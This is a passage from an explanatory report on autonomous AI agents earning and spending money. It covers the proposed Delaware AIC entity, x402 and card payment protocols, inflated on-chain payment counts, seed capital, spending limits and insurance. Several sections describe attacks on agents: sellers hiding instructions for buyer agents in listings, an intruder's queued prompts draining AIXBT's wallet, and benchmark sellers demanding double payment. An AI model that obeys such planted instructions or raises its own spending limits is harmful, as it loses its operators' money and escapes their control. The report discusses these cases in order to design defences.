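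The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes, which assume that a company has members, and that courts would be unlikely to accept the result. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought the method would work and was alarmed by it. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to be most successful in crime, because there would be nobody to punish. He also doubted that states competing for company fees would ban such companies.

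Scherer's objection seems strong, since a judge faced with an unpaid creditor would have little reason to favour the reading that leaves nobody in charge. But even if Bayern is right and the company can legally exist, it would have nobody to list as its responsible party with the IRS or as the individual in control at a bank, so it could still be unable to open an account.

John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from running a company without a human in charge. But Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an agent probably couldn't start an LLC in her state because of the "human touches" in its rules, Government Technology reported.

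The two now jointly promote a new kind of company. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form would make agents' actions traceable and give injured parties an entity to sue. Without one, they expect this activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of the courts.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in a supervised 30-month test. An AI would manage the company and legally be "an agent of the AIC", a status software generally lacks today. The AIC could own property and pursue any lawful business except banking. But it would need exactly one member, either a person or an ordinary Delaware entity, and would dissolve if it had none. One AIC couldn't be the member of another, so two AICs couldn't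 own each other as Bayern suggested.

The member would have to put in enough cash at the start to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and add more whenever the company fell below that minimum. If the AI manager disappeared, the member would have to run the business until it appointed a new one, which it would have to do within 30 days. Only the member could sue to enforce the company's rights. Anyone joining the test would also have to be able to shut the agent down.

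In return, the member would generally not be liable for the company's debts, with exceptions for fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business outside the company's stated purpose. The law professor Andrew Baker called this protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In October, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware for its safety assessments and warned that federal legislation could follow. The bill was still a draft on 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), and Spotlight Delaware expects lawmakers to introduce it next year.

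If it passes, a profitable agent could run an AIC for months without help and decide how to reinvest the surplus. If the AIC struggled, its member would have to top up its capital or close it, and creditors could enforce the duty to pay. The member would receive whatever remained after the company closed and paid its debts.

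## How does an agent find what it needs and pay for it?

An agent with a wallet but no bank account can already buy some services over the web in about a second. Suppose the permit agent gets an order for a town whose current fees it can't find with an ordinary web search. It needs one look-up in a database of local regulations, for which a seller might charge one cent. The agent has to find that seller, then pay in a way the seller accepts.

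### Where an agent can look

An agent can find the most suppliers through ordinary web search. It can read their price pages and email the sales department when a page gives no price. But most suppliers expect a customer to open an account and enter a card number, so the agent may find a good database and have no way to pay for it.

Some directories are written for software to read, and they list services that a program can pay for directly. The best-known is the Bazaar, a catalogue for x402, a payment protocol that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A year later the Bazaar listed over 13,000 servers, according to *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026).

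Many of its listings don't lead to a working service. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined the catalogue in June and found 25,163 listings for the Base blockchain, which shared only 811 payment addresses. Two sellers had produced more than three quarters of the listings from templates and had earned about $2,234 between them. Only 249 of the 811 addresses had ever received at least $10. When Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 replied with a demand for payment. The share of working hosts may be higher, because a host that was briefly offline would have been counted as not working, but the permit agent should still expect to try more than one host.

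Agents also publish descriptions of themselves, such as the files linked from the ERC-8004 register. In autumn 2026, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count by a small data site, showed 1.68 million agents on the register, of which 12% had a readable description. Of the 2,040 agent hosts the site contacted, 270 responded. *The Agent Economy* instead proposes a system based on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to tools. Every tool would offer the same interface, so an agent could compare suppliers and switch between them without changing its code.

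Unlike directories, marketplaces also handle the order and sometimes hold the payment until the work is done. ASPERN counted about 414,000 jobs that agents on Base gave to other agents, and about $1 million in total settled payments between agents. If the two figures cover the same jobs, the average job paid around $2.40. On Olas, another network where agents hire agents, the marketplace had 100 suppliers and had handled 3.4 million paid requests.

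### How well agents compare offers

Finding several sellers helps only if the agent can choose well among them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, an AI agent represented each of the 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent didn't know which businesses could provide this or what they would charge, but it could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay.

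The researchers scored each purchase by its benefit to the customer:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items requested, so if the dish costs $11 on average, it is worth $22 to the customer. If the customer buys it for $10, they gain $12 at a restaurant that meets every requirement but lose $10 at one without the live music they asked for.

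When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through the results. The commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu items and ignoring the other requirements.

More search results made the choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to a hundred, the total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 limited to little reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The models accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of a quick reply at 10 to 30 times, which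 would reward suppliers for speed over price or quality.

Some sellers in the experiment advertised fake awards and reviews, or hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they did work on GPT-4o and two small open models, which often sent all their payments to the dishonest seller when it used hidden instructions.

These models are more than a year old, and current ones may well shop better. The simulated agents also had no memory of earlier purchases, whereas a business buys many of the same things every week and can learn which suppliers are reliable.

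Taking the first acceptable offer also makes sense when the purchase is small. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, reading a 3,000-token offer costs 2.4 cents, more than twice the price of the look-up, so the permit agent would lose money by comparing even two sellers for a single look-up. It should compare suppliers of inference instead, because it spends $9 a day on inference and a supplier that was 10% cheaper would save it $27 a month.

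### Paying one cent

The designers of the web expected programs to pay for pages one day. The 1997 version of HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange pages, reserved the reply code 402 for "Payment Required", according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). The code went almost unused because nobody had a cheap way to collect small sums. Card processors typically charge at least 30 cents plus a percentage, so the fee on the permit agent's look-up would be thirty times its price. x402 combines the 402 reply with stablecoins, which cost a fraction of a cent to transfer on some blockchains.

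The purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the town's fee table.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and attaches its terms: the price, the address to pay, and the tokens and blockchains it accepts.
3. The agent chooses one of these options and signs an authorisation to transfer one cent to the address. It then repeats the request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
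4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the fee table with a receipt for the payment.

An x402 payment takes two exchanges of messages between buyer and server, with no sign-up or contract, according to *How it works*, the documentation of Polygon, a blockchain that supports the protocol. Cloudflare, the internet company that helped develop x402, says the buyer needs only a wallet. The facilitator never holds the money, and it can't redirect the payment because the buyer's signature covers the amount and the recipient.

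x402's documentation describes an optional payment identifier that lets an agent repeat a request after a lost connection without paying twice. Another option has the seller sign its offers and receipts, which gives the buyer evidence in a dispute. Neither gets the money back. The permit agent pays before it sees the fee table, and if the table turns out to be five years old, it can only stop buying from that seller. This is tolerable at one cent but would be reckless at $500.

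Larger orders need escrow, in which a third party or a smart contract holds the money until delivery. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, describes a proposed standard called ERC-8183 that would provide escrow for jobs between agents. A merchant checkout on Base already uses escrow, and in August 2026 it released 168,413 payments to sellers and refunded 70, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). The low refund rate is encouraging, but many of the buyers may have been people, since payments through the main processor averaged about $32.

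The low cost of x402 also depends on a subsidy from facilitators, who pay the network fees. Bitquery estimates that these fees come to about a fifth of a typical agent's payment on Base. If facilitators passed them on, one-cent services would become noticeably more expensive.

Version 2 of the protocol lets developers add blockchains and tokens as plug-ins, according to x402's announcement. But *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the value moved in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. An agent that pays its suppliers in USDC doesn't need a bank, but it depends on Circle, which can freeze the agent's tokens.

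### Cards and signed limits

Card companies and their partners have built alternatives for agents that act for a customer. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) comes from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. An agent authorises a spending limit at the start of a session and then makes many small payments within that limit, without a blockchain transaction for each one. A $10 limit would cover a thousand one-cent look-ups. MPP works with ordinary money as well as stablecoins, and Visa has contributed a version for cards. MPP's directory listed over 100 services at launch, according to the data company Dune, which was one of them. OpenAI and Stripe's narrower Agentic Commerce Protocol lets a person buy something from a shop without leaving a conversation with an AI assistant.

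Google's AP2 lets sellers and payment companies check whether an agent has permission to buy. A person signs a mandate, a digital document that limits what the agent may purchase, and they check each order against it. *Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, a guide by the European payments company Worldline, gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to buy a particular pair of trainers on release day if they cost less than €250.

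The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides this permission in two. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment provider that it may pay for them. If the shopper is present, they see the finished order and approve both. If they will be absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds the trainers at €230, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact order with its own key and presents them with the open ones. Conventional software, not a language model, must check that the order is within the limits. The agent can't present the same open mandate again unless the first order was rejected, so it can't buy two pairs.

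AP2 requires the person to give informed consent on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, which a language model isn't allowed to control. An agent that acts for no person or company has nobody to give that consent. The specification also accepts mandates signed by approved agent providers, so a company could sign for the agents it runs, but then those agents would be acting for the company.

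AP2 would suit the teacher with the sheet-music agent. She could sign a mandate for hosting up to $60 a month, and a thief who took over the agent could spend no more than that. But AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and each renewal would require her to intervene.

An agent without a principal can use x402 or the stablecoin version of MPP, but not card schemes, which need a cardholder, or AP2, which needs somebody to sign. x402 is also more dangerous for the agent, because the protocol has no confirmation step or review queue where anyone could catch a bad purchase. Any spending limit has to come from the wallet's own software.

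### What a wallet can buy

Inference is the largest category of purchase over x402, followed by data and search, according to FintecDaily's summary of an October 2026 report by the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis. A typical answer from a model costs about two cents, and a piece of generated code costs about eight. OpenRouter and AI/ML API sell access to models for cryptocurrency, according to Qu and colleagues. Agents also pay for automated security checks on software, and Dune sells database queries at five cents a credit to agents without an account.

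Servers are harder to buy. Some cloud companies take cryptocurrency but still ask for an account. Christopher says Conway Cloud, the Automaton's marketplace, offers Linux servers for stablecoins with no registration, though it was unproven at launch. Some registrars also sell domain names for cryptocurrency, but the buyer of a .com address must supply a name and contact details, which an agent would have to borrow or invent.

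Agents can pay for human labour, as the agent Saul did when it recruited fifty testers for its iPhone app. The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents book people for errands and other physical tasks. x402 suits such jobs poorly because the agent has to pay before it knows whether the person did the work, and it often can't check afterwards.

An agent can buy little with a wallet from businesses that sell mainly to people. Large advertising platforms generally want a card or bank account and verify who the advertiser is. For similar reasons, the agent can't rent an office or buy insurance or most software subscriptions. The permit agent could pay at most about $13.50 of its $23.50 in daily costs from a wallet. The rest is for advertising, without which it would have few customers.

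### How much of the trade is genuine?

Published counts of x402 payments vary because the blockchain doesn't record the web request that led to a payment. Xiong and colleagues explain that an x402 payment looks exactly like any other transfer made by the same kind of signed authorisation. Analysts therefore have to choose which transfers to include. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports Chainalysis's count for Base. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives totals that Visa adjusted itself, while Bitquery counted every dollar transfer of the relevant kind on five blockchains.

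| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigera Naón | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | 138 million | not given |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

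The last figure is so much larger because 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains, which has nothing to do with agents.

Most of the remaining payments probably aren't trade either. Ling and colleagues traced where the money in each wallet came from and where it went next. They found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which had most often been funded by the same source. Only 15% reached anyone outside such a group. Some of the linked groups may belong to companies that manage wallets for many real customers, so they don't call the payments within those groups fictitious. They conclude that genuine trade over the 280 days was worth between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached independent sellers in the Bazaar,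 and $20.3 million, the amount they couldn't prove to be fictitious.

Anyone can produce such numbers cheaply. One operator put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own address. That address returned 98% of the money to the original funder, so the exercise cost the operator less than $7,000. Three other wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another.

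Operators have a reason to do this, since public rankings list services by number of payments and promoters of some crypto tokens cite those numbers. Facilitators also pay the network fees. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the daily number of payments began its largest sustained fall. Some operators were closing their wallets at about the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

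Speculation accounts for another part. The first surge, in October 2025, followed the launch of a token called PING that people could create by making x402 payments. Hodge also found that much of the volume in late 2025 looked like the minting of meme tokens, which people buy hoping the price will rise.

To estimate how much of the trade came from AI agents, Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, about half of the total. He then applied two tests. The looser one counts a payer as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. By that test, agents accounted for 7.5% of the $25.6 million. The stricter one also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in the ERC-8004 register or payments to more than one seller. By that test, the agents' share was 0.6%, or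 about $154,000.

Both tests are based on the assumption that a script pays the same price repeatedly while an agent shops around. Hodge admits that this could exclude a real agent that buys one thing from one supplier. It could also lead to scripts being counted as agents. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. That wallet and a cycle of one-cent payments on Polygon made up most of what Bitquery classed as agent payments. Without these, about 2.2 million payments a month remained, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers.

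Chainalysis is more optimistic. Its head of research, Eric Jardine, told Grigera Naón that growth was likely to be exponential. By the third quarter of 2026, the typical new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. About 90% of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Chainalysis interprets this as a sign that developers now use agents for regular work.

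The same pattern would appear if operators were filling wallets to make payments to themselves. Ling and colleagues found that wallets in linked groups were the most persistent, with only about 2% active on just one day, compared with 73% of wallets overall. If the deposits do come from developers, as Chainalysis believes, the agents are spending their developers' money, and regular top-ups are evidence that people find the agents useful but also that the agents don't earn enough to cover their own spending.

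A better sign of real demand is that some sellers keep making sales from month to month. Half of the 54,383 addresses that took a payment on Base in August earned $2.50 or less that month, according to Bitquery. But of the roughly 1,300 sellers that received ten or more payments in July, about three quarters were still selling in August. People may be initiating many of these purchases. Ling and colleagues found that wallets paying independent sellers in the Bazaar were much busier at some hours of the day than others, while wallets in the closed loops paid at an almost constant rate.

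Hodge estimates that agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month over x402. The permit agent costs about $705 a month to run, so all of that spending would cover the costs of seven to fifteen such agents. An agent supporting itself through sales therefore has to sell mostly to people, and most people pay by card into an account opened by someone with a legal identity.

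## Where does the starting money come from, and how is it protected?

An agent has to pay for inference and advertising before its first sale, so its first money must come from somebody else. There are four possible sources:

| Source | Who loses if the agent fails | Does the money count as earnings? |
|---|---|---|
| A gift or budget | The person or company that gave it | No |
| Selling a token | Whoever holds the token | No |
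| Customer deposits | The customer, or a card processor that has to refund the customer | Only after the agent delivers |
| A loan | The lender, or whoever guaranteed the loan | No |

Nearly all of the starting money comes from humans, as Human Pages' *An AI Agent Built a Product to Pay Its Own AWS Bill* points out. Human Pages runs a website where agents hire people, so it has a stake in the subject, but the point is hard to dispute.

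A company that uses agents often keeps the money itself and lets the agent draw on it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that agents working for companies need money of their own. Keeping the money is safer for the company, but the agent can't build up a surplus and loses its funding when the company withdraws permission. An agent has more control over money given to it in its own wallet. In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his agent Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to make $1 million, according to the news site ForkLog.

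### Why selling a token isn't revenue

Anyone can create a token on a blockchain and name it after an agent. Soon after Lobstar Wilde started, strangers did this, arranged for the agent's wallet to receive fees from the token, and sent it 5% of the supply. Truth Terminal, an earlier chatbot, also became rich through tokens that other people had created, and neither agent had to sell any work.

An agent that sells tokens to pay its bills is raising capital, much as a start-up does when it sells shares, though token buyers often get no claim on profits and mostly hope to resell at a higher price. The money comes from outsiders, but it doesn't show whether the agent's work is worth what it costs. The agent also has fewer tokens left after each sale unless it creates more, which dilutes the existing ones, whereas selling a permit report doesn't reduce how many it can sell later.

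The price of an agent's token can have little to do with the agent's performance. On 22 February, Lobstar Wilde gave away its whole holding of its token by mistake. The price then rose, by 32% according to *AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* and by 190% according to Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*. Buyers were apparently responding to the publicity.

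A token's quoted price can also greatly overstate how long it could fund an agent. The recipient sold the tokens and made about $40,000, or 9% of the $441,780 in Le's headline. At the permit agent's operating cost of $23.50 a day, $441,780 would last 51 years, while $40,000 would last less than five.

Trading fees are a harder case because they can keep coming in. If an agent received 1% of all trading in its token, $2,350 of trading a day would cover the permit agent's costs. An entertaining agent arguably earns these fees, since its audience pays through trading instead of subscriptions. That argument would be more convincing if people kept trading after they stopped expecting the price to rise. A token that buyers can exchange for the agent's services works like a gift voucher, and the agent earns the money when it does the work.

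### Lending to a borrower with nothing to seize

A lender normally wants something it can seize or someone it can sue. A new agent has no assets, and *The Agent Economy* adds that nobody can imprison or meaningfully fine it. Legal personhood alone wouldn't change this. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents would also need assets in their own names that a court could take to pay damages.

Lenders on blockchains have the same problem with human borrowers, because they often don't know who the borrowers are. They first responded by requiring a deposit worth more than the loan, according to Chainlink's *Introduction to Undercollateralized Lending*. Such loans suit a trader who wants cash without selling their coins, but they are useless as seed capital, because an agent that could deposit $400 wouldn't need to borrow $300.

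Without a deposit, a lender has to charge enough interest to cover its losses on agents that fail. Suppose it lends $300 to the permit agent, which has a 61% chance of going broke at some point, and recovers nothing if it does. To break even, the lender would need about $769 back from each agent that survived. That is more than two years of the agent's surplus, and repaying it would raise the agent's chance of failing.

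*The Agent Economy* proposes that agents pledge their reputations instead of assets. A lender can't sell a reputation as it could a house, so the pledge protects the lender only by giving the borrower something to lose. The easier it is to build a new reputation, the weaker that protection is, and fake reviews can make it very easy.

Actual lending to agents is rare. In *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money* (George, 2026), an AI agent describes trying to borrow from a service called Clawloan in February 2026. The request failed with a server error, and Clawloan held $71 and had made no loans. Another service, KarmaBank, offers agents up to 1,000 USDC based on their standing on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But KarmaBank lends on a test network, where tokens have no real value (Open Skill Index, *KarmaBank*).

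The best candidate for a real loan to an AI agent is one that Bank of Bots, an American start-up, announced in 2026 as the world's first. The agent applied, signed the agreement with its own key and received USDC in a wallet. But according to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), its human operator had passed an identity check, and the lender based its decision only partly on the agent's payment record. Neither FF News nor The Paypers, another trade publication, gives the loan's size or says whether the agent repaid it.

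Both publications describe the wallet as under the agent's own control. But Bank of Bots' instructions on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, describe a wallet with three keys, held by the agent, its operator and Bank of Bots. Each payment needs approval from any two of them. If the borrower had this kind of wallet, it couldn't spend the loan alone, and the operator and the lender could move the money without it. That would be a sensible precaution for a lender, but it would also make the loan look more like one to the operator.

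George suggests lending for a specific task. The lender would pay for the computing, and the agent would repay the loan from what the customer pays. This would reduce the risk of an agent disappearing with the cash. It could help with a large job that pays on completion, but it wouldn't help the permit agent much, because that agent spends $20 on advertising before it has an order for a lender to rely on.

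### Profitable but out of cash

Working capital is the money a business needs to cover the gap between paying its suppliers and being paid by its customers. The business has to pay for advertising and stock before it makes a sale. If the sheet-music agent sold bound copies, it would have to pay a printer months before it sold the last one.

Card payments can widen the gap. Processors often pay out several days after a sale, and they may hold back part of a new or risky seller's income for months in case customers demand refunds. Suppose the permit agent's processor pays after seven days and keeps 10% of each sale for 180 days. The agent spends $164.50 in its first week and receives nothing. After that it receives $22.05 a day and spends $23.50. Its $300 of seed capital runs out after about 100 days, even though it has made a profit of $1 a day and the processor owes it about $400.

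The shortage grows as sales rise, because the processor holds back more money. An agent that takes stablecoins gets its money immediately, but few people looking for a permit report would pay that way.

Customer deposits can provide the money an agent needs to start a job. The permit agent's customers already pay before it spends $18 on inference to write their reports. On a larger job, it could ask for half in advance. A cautious customer might prefer escrow, but then the agent can't use the money until it delivers. If an agent spends deposits on finding new customers, it may need the new customers' deposits to finish the old orders. If sales then slow down, the last customers lose their money and may have nobody to sue.

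### Theft, error and deception

An agent can also lose its capital quickly. AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether, about $106,200, on 18 March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an intruder reportedly got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two prompts telling it to transfer the money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the operators then paused the dashboard and moved its keys. The main problem was the stolen access, and a more sceptical model might well have obeyed the instructions too, because they came through the operators' own channel.

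Lobstar Wilde's loss seems to have been an error. A user on X asked it for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars at most, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent 52.43 million tokens, which ForkLog valued at about $250,000, and later posted that it had meant to send $4. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, says it sent a thousand times the intended number. The story about the uncle was probably invented, but it persuaded the agent to give away only a small sum. Most of the loss came from the mistake in the amount. Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt.

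Deception usually costs less per payment but can happen every day. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 shopping tasks each, using real USDC and simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Nine of the models fell for a trap at least once. When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. They accepted a price above the seller's own list price in 60 of 343 cases.

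The best models were much more careful. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon failed only one task each, and none made a payment or budget error. Models from the same company could differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay a second time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. The budgets were tiny, each model tried each task only once, and the researchers work for BlockRun, which sells access to models. Still, the choice of model clearly matters for an agent that buys from strangers.

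Refusing a dishonest charge can cost more than paying it. In one task, a seller demanded another $0.001 for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010, while Sonnet paid again. Sonnet failed the task but spent $0.013 overall, compared with $0.022 for Opus. An agent living off its own earnings might reasonably pay the extra $0.001 once and then avoid the seller.

Some agents lose money by overrunning their budgets. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases since 2023. One cause is a retry loop, in which the software keeps repeating a failing call. Each call costs a few cents, but the total can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan gathered the cases from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

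### What limits prevent

The permit agent could protect its $300 with these controls:

| Control | Possible rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | No payment over $20 | One error or theft emptying the wallet |
| Daily cap | No more than $25 a day | Many small bad payments adding up |
| Approved payees | Only known suppliers | Transfers to a stranger |
| Minimum reserve | Below $165, pay only for open orders and hosting | Spending the bill money on an experiment |
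| Approval threshold | A person confirms payments over $10 | Unusual purchases that are still within the cap |
| Separate wallets | Keep $50 for daily use and the rest under another key | A thief with one key taking everything |

These rules work only if the agent can't choose, or be persuaded, to ignore them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* therefore recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, where they still apply if the rest of the software misbehaves. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, checks daily, weekly and monthly totals and sets the money aside in the same step, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the last $10. If an agent has several spending policies, AESP approves a payment that any one of them allows, so a generous policy can override a strict one.

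Companies can already buy some of this protection. Mercury, an American financial company, launched cards for agents in August 2026. The business sets the budget and the permitted merchants, and the agent can't raise its own limit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026).

A cap on each payment would have reduced AIXBT's loss, provided the intruder couldn't change the cap from the same dashboard. It might not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, because a cap in dollars needs a reliable price for the token, and estimates of the transfer's value ranged from $250,000 to over $440,000. A rule against sending more than a small share of any holding would have worked better. Neither rule would stop a seller from charging twice for a purchase of a tenth of a cent. To prevent that, Chen and colleagues suggest using ordinary software to check each request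 against the agent's receipts and the seller's list price.

A daily cap also needs somebody to notice the theft. If a thief takes $25 a day and a person checks the account every three days, the agent loses at most $75. If nobody checks, the $300 lasts 12 days.

Caps on the wallet may also not cover the largest cost, which is inference. In a second part of Chen and colleagues' test, in which agents bought data to answer financial questions, inference made up between 58% and 99.9% of total spending. Per question, Claude Fable 5.2 spent less than a cent on data and $2.20 on inference.

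### What limits cost

A spending cap blocks purchases regardless of whether they are good or bad. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested a $100 daily budget in a simulated payment system. The budget cut total spending from $550 to $400, which the paper presents as a 27% saving. But $100 of that $150 came from ordinary purchases, half of which were blocked after the budget ran out. The other $50 came from the trial designed to overspend.

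The cap costs an agent most when it has something to invest in. The permit agent could spend $100 on reorganising its work and save $3 a day. A $25 daily cap leaves it only $1.50 a day after operating costs, so paying in instalments would take 67 days, and the delay would cost it $200 in lost savings. If the supplier wanted the $100 at once, the cap would rule out the purchase.

Spending caps on inference also tie up working capital. To stop a call before it exceeds the budget, the software has to estimate the call's cost and reserve that amount. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the real cost, so an operator that spends $500 a day on a thousand sessions would have to reserve up to $3,000. With a more exact estimate, the software reserves almost nothing extra, but each call takes one or two seconds longer.

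An agent that grows will eventually need higher limits. If the agent can raise them itself, so can a thief who takes control of it. AESP requires a human to authorise any change that gives the agent more freedom, which is safe but means the agent can't reinvest on a larger scale without human help. A fixed formula could remove the need for human approval, for example by raising the limit in line with the last three months' revenue. The formula would have to exclude payments from linked wallets, or a thief could raise the limit by making fake purchases.

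### What insurance covers

Insurance could protect a small agent from losses larger than its reserves, but ordinary business policies increasingly exclude AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick says it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use such exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, that the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which might otherwise pay if a faulty permit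 report led to a fine.

Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation, including cover for autonomous agents. Its policy pays legal costs and liabilities when an AI system doesn't perform as intended, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC, another start-up, audits agents by trying to make them fail and bases its prices on how safe they are. Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026).

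Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, said that most companies had no AI-specific insurance (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

Liability insurance pays for harm to other people, so it wouldn't replace money stolen from an agent's wallet. Cyber insurance is more likely to cover that, but its terms are unsettled. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes insurers trying to decide whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker, and who is liable when its actions cause a loss.

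All these products are for organisations, which can sign a policy, answer questions about their controls and receive a payout. An agent with no person or company behind it couldn't sign a policy in its own right. The permit agent's owner could apply on its behalf, but any premium above $365 a year would exceed the agent's surplus.

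## What can an agent sell?

The permit agent makes only about $30 a month, partly because it has to pay for nearly every customer it finds. Another line of work might suit it better. An agent could do commissioned work for clients, trade, publish music or books, run a small online service, or look for security flaws for rewards. Agents already have many of the skills these jobs need, but they have more trouble reaching someone who will pay.

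### Freelance projects

The best evidence on whether agents can do paid work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests them on 240 past commissions, mostly collected from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief and files, along with a professional's finished work. One asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another asks for an engagement ring to be redesigned with a different stone. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large commissions raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

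The agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and give it one of three scores:

1. A reasonable client would reject it.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

An agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects that score 2 or 3. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public ranking of results, three evaluators vote on each project and agree 94.4% of the time.

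In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six of 240 projects. Scale Labs found that nearly half of the failed projects were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The current leader is Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) ranks Claude Opus 5.5 second at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third at 20.8%.

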